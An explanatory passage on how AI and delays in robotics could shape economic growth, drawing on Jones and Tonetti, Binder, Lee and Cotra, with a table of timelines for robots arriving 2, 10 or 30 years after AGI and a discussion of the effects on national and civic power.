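The history of computers gives some support to the idea of weak links. Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Over 30 years, a three-point gap makes machines about 2.4 times as productive relative to workers as they were at the start. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving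 tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. This shift accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower growth than people who expect an industrial explosion. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from their paper in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor reports that in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where everything improves at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double output in under six years. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

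The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation earlier than the date in the paper, and attributes much of the gap between 13% and 30% to this difference. The disagreement is therefore partly about AI and robots, and economic theory can't settle it. Jones thinks it quite possible that growth will accelerate, but only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. His version of full automation explicitly includes advanced robots for physical tasks.

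Growth models give different answers mainly because their assumptions differ about whether automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which AI could in principle cause a growth singularity but sectors that are hard to improve hold growth back. It also describes a newer model in which a singularity can happen despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that, under certain conditions, automation spreads quickly enough to outweigh the Baumol effect and eventually reaches every task.

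A temporary gap in what robots can do is therefore much less serious than a permanent one. The value of σ can also change. When an engineer redesigns a control cabinet so that a simple robot can swap its modules, cheap modules replace skilled repair, and a shortage of dexterous hands does less harm.

Binder's breakdown of work allows a rough estimate of how much AI could raise output with no new robots. In his self-expanding industrial economy, about 33% of the labour needs movement and dexterity. If AI did everything else and people moved freely into the remaining jobs, output could roughly triple before workers ran short. If people also had to operate all the vehicles and do all the inspections, they would do 47% of the labour and output could only double.

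Tripling over ten years would mean growth of almost 12% a year, compared with the roughly 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. That might count as transformative. But the tripling would happen only once and would require far more equipment, since running today's machines around the clock would only about double output. After that, growth would slow until robots could do more of the work.

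By the same calculation, Lee's view seems less pessimistic about growth than about self-sufficiency. If companies automate 95–99% of jobs, as he expects, output could in principle grow 20- to 100-fold before labour ran short. His point about the mine in Chile is a good reason to expect less growth than that, because people who lose office jobs in Ohio can't easily do the last 1% of the work at the mine.

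Output would also take a little over nine years to reach Binder's limit of twenty times its starting level, if the first two doublings took 4.3 and 2.3 years, as in his model, and each later one took 1.2. Robots that could do 95% of the work at the start would have those nine years to learn the rest.

### If robots arrive 2, 10 or 30 years after AGI

The next table shows scenarios in which AGI arrives in 2030 and robots able to do nearly all physical work follow after a delay. The physical economy then grows along the path just described, reaching ten times its starting size in about eight years. The last two columns show when AI could do without people if deploying the robots takes two years, which is close to Cotra's view, or 10 to 20 years, which is Lee's estimate of the time from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of robots.

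| Delay after AGI | Physical output has grown tenfold | Self-sufficient AI, with two years to deploy robots | Self-sufficient AI, with 10–20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2040 | 2034 | 2042–2052 |
| 10 years | 2048 | 2042 | 2050–2060 |
| 30 years | 2068 | 2062 | 2070–2080 |

Cotra's median of about 2036 is close to the earliest date in the table, while Lee's, in the mid-2070s, is in the range at the bottom right. Their medians could differ by forty years even if they agreed on when AGI will arrive.

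Two years is probably too short for deployment unless factories have already expanded. According to Epoch AI, today's supply of precision gearboxes would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, or about a million in two years. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, although many could be simpler than humanoids. The table would not apply if AI developed tiny self-copying machines instead.

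A two-year delay in robotics makes little difference to forecasts of growth, since even the first doubling of the physical economy takes longer than that. A ten-year delay also seemed minor when AGI itself might have been several decades away. For someone who expects TED-AI before 2028, a ten-year delay would now be by far the longest part of the wait for an industrial explosion. In the meantime, growth would come from AI directing people and running companies better. With a 30-year delay, the economy could exhaust most of those gains long before the robots arrived, and it might look more like the one Jones and Tonetti describe.

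The effect on national power depends on whether the delay in robotics is the same everywhere. If all countries have to wait for capable robots, large workforces and existing factories keep their value for longer. The leader in AI would still have an advantage in cyberattacks, weapons design and research, but would need people to build the weapons. This would favour a country like China, whose companies already make most of the world's humanoid robots, more than a small country with excellent software.

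If only one country has to wait, the gap widens every year. Along the path in the table, a two-year lead would give a country only about 40% more electricity, but a country with a ten-year lead would have almost 30 times as much as a rival that had not started. Binder expects a country's population to matter much less by then, because a small state with automated factories could field more firepower than a far more populous one without them.

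Binder also worries about power within countries. Governments need their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage over them. Rulers with plenty of oil can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. A delay in robotics would preserve some of this leverage, because governments would still need people for physical work such as repairing power lines.

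The delay depends partly on AI itself, because capable AI would help design the robots. If thinking were 60% of the remaining work and AI made it instant, work that would take five years at today's human pace would take two years after AGI, 25 years of work would take ten, and 75 years of work would take 30. Lee extrapolates from the human pace, so part of his disagreement with Cotra is about how much of that time was spent waiting rather than thinking.
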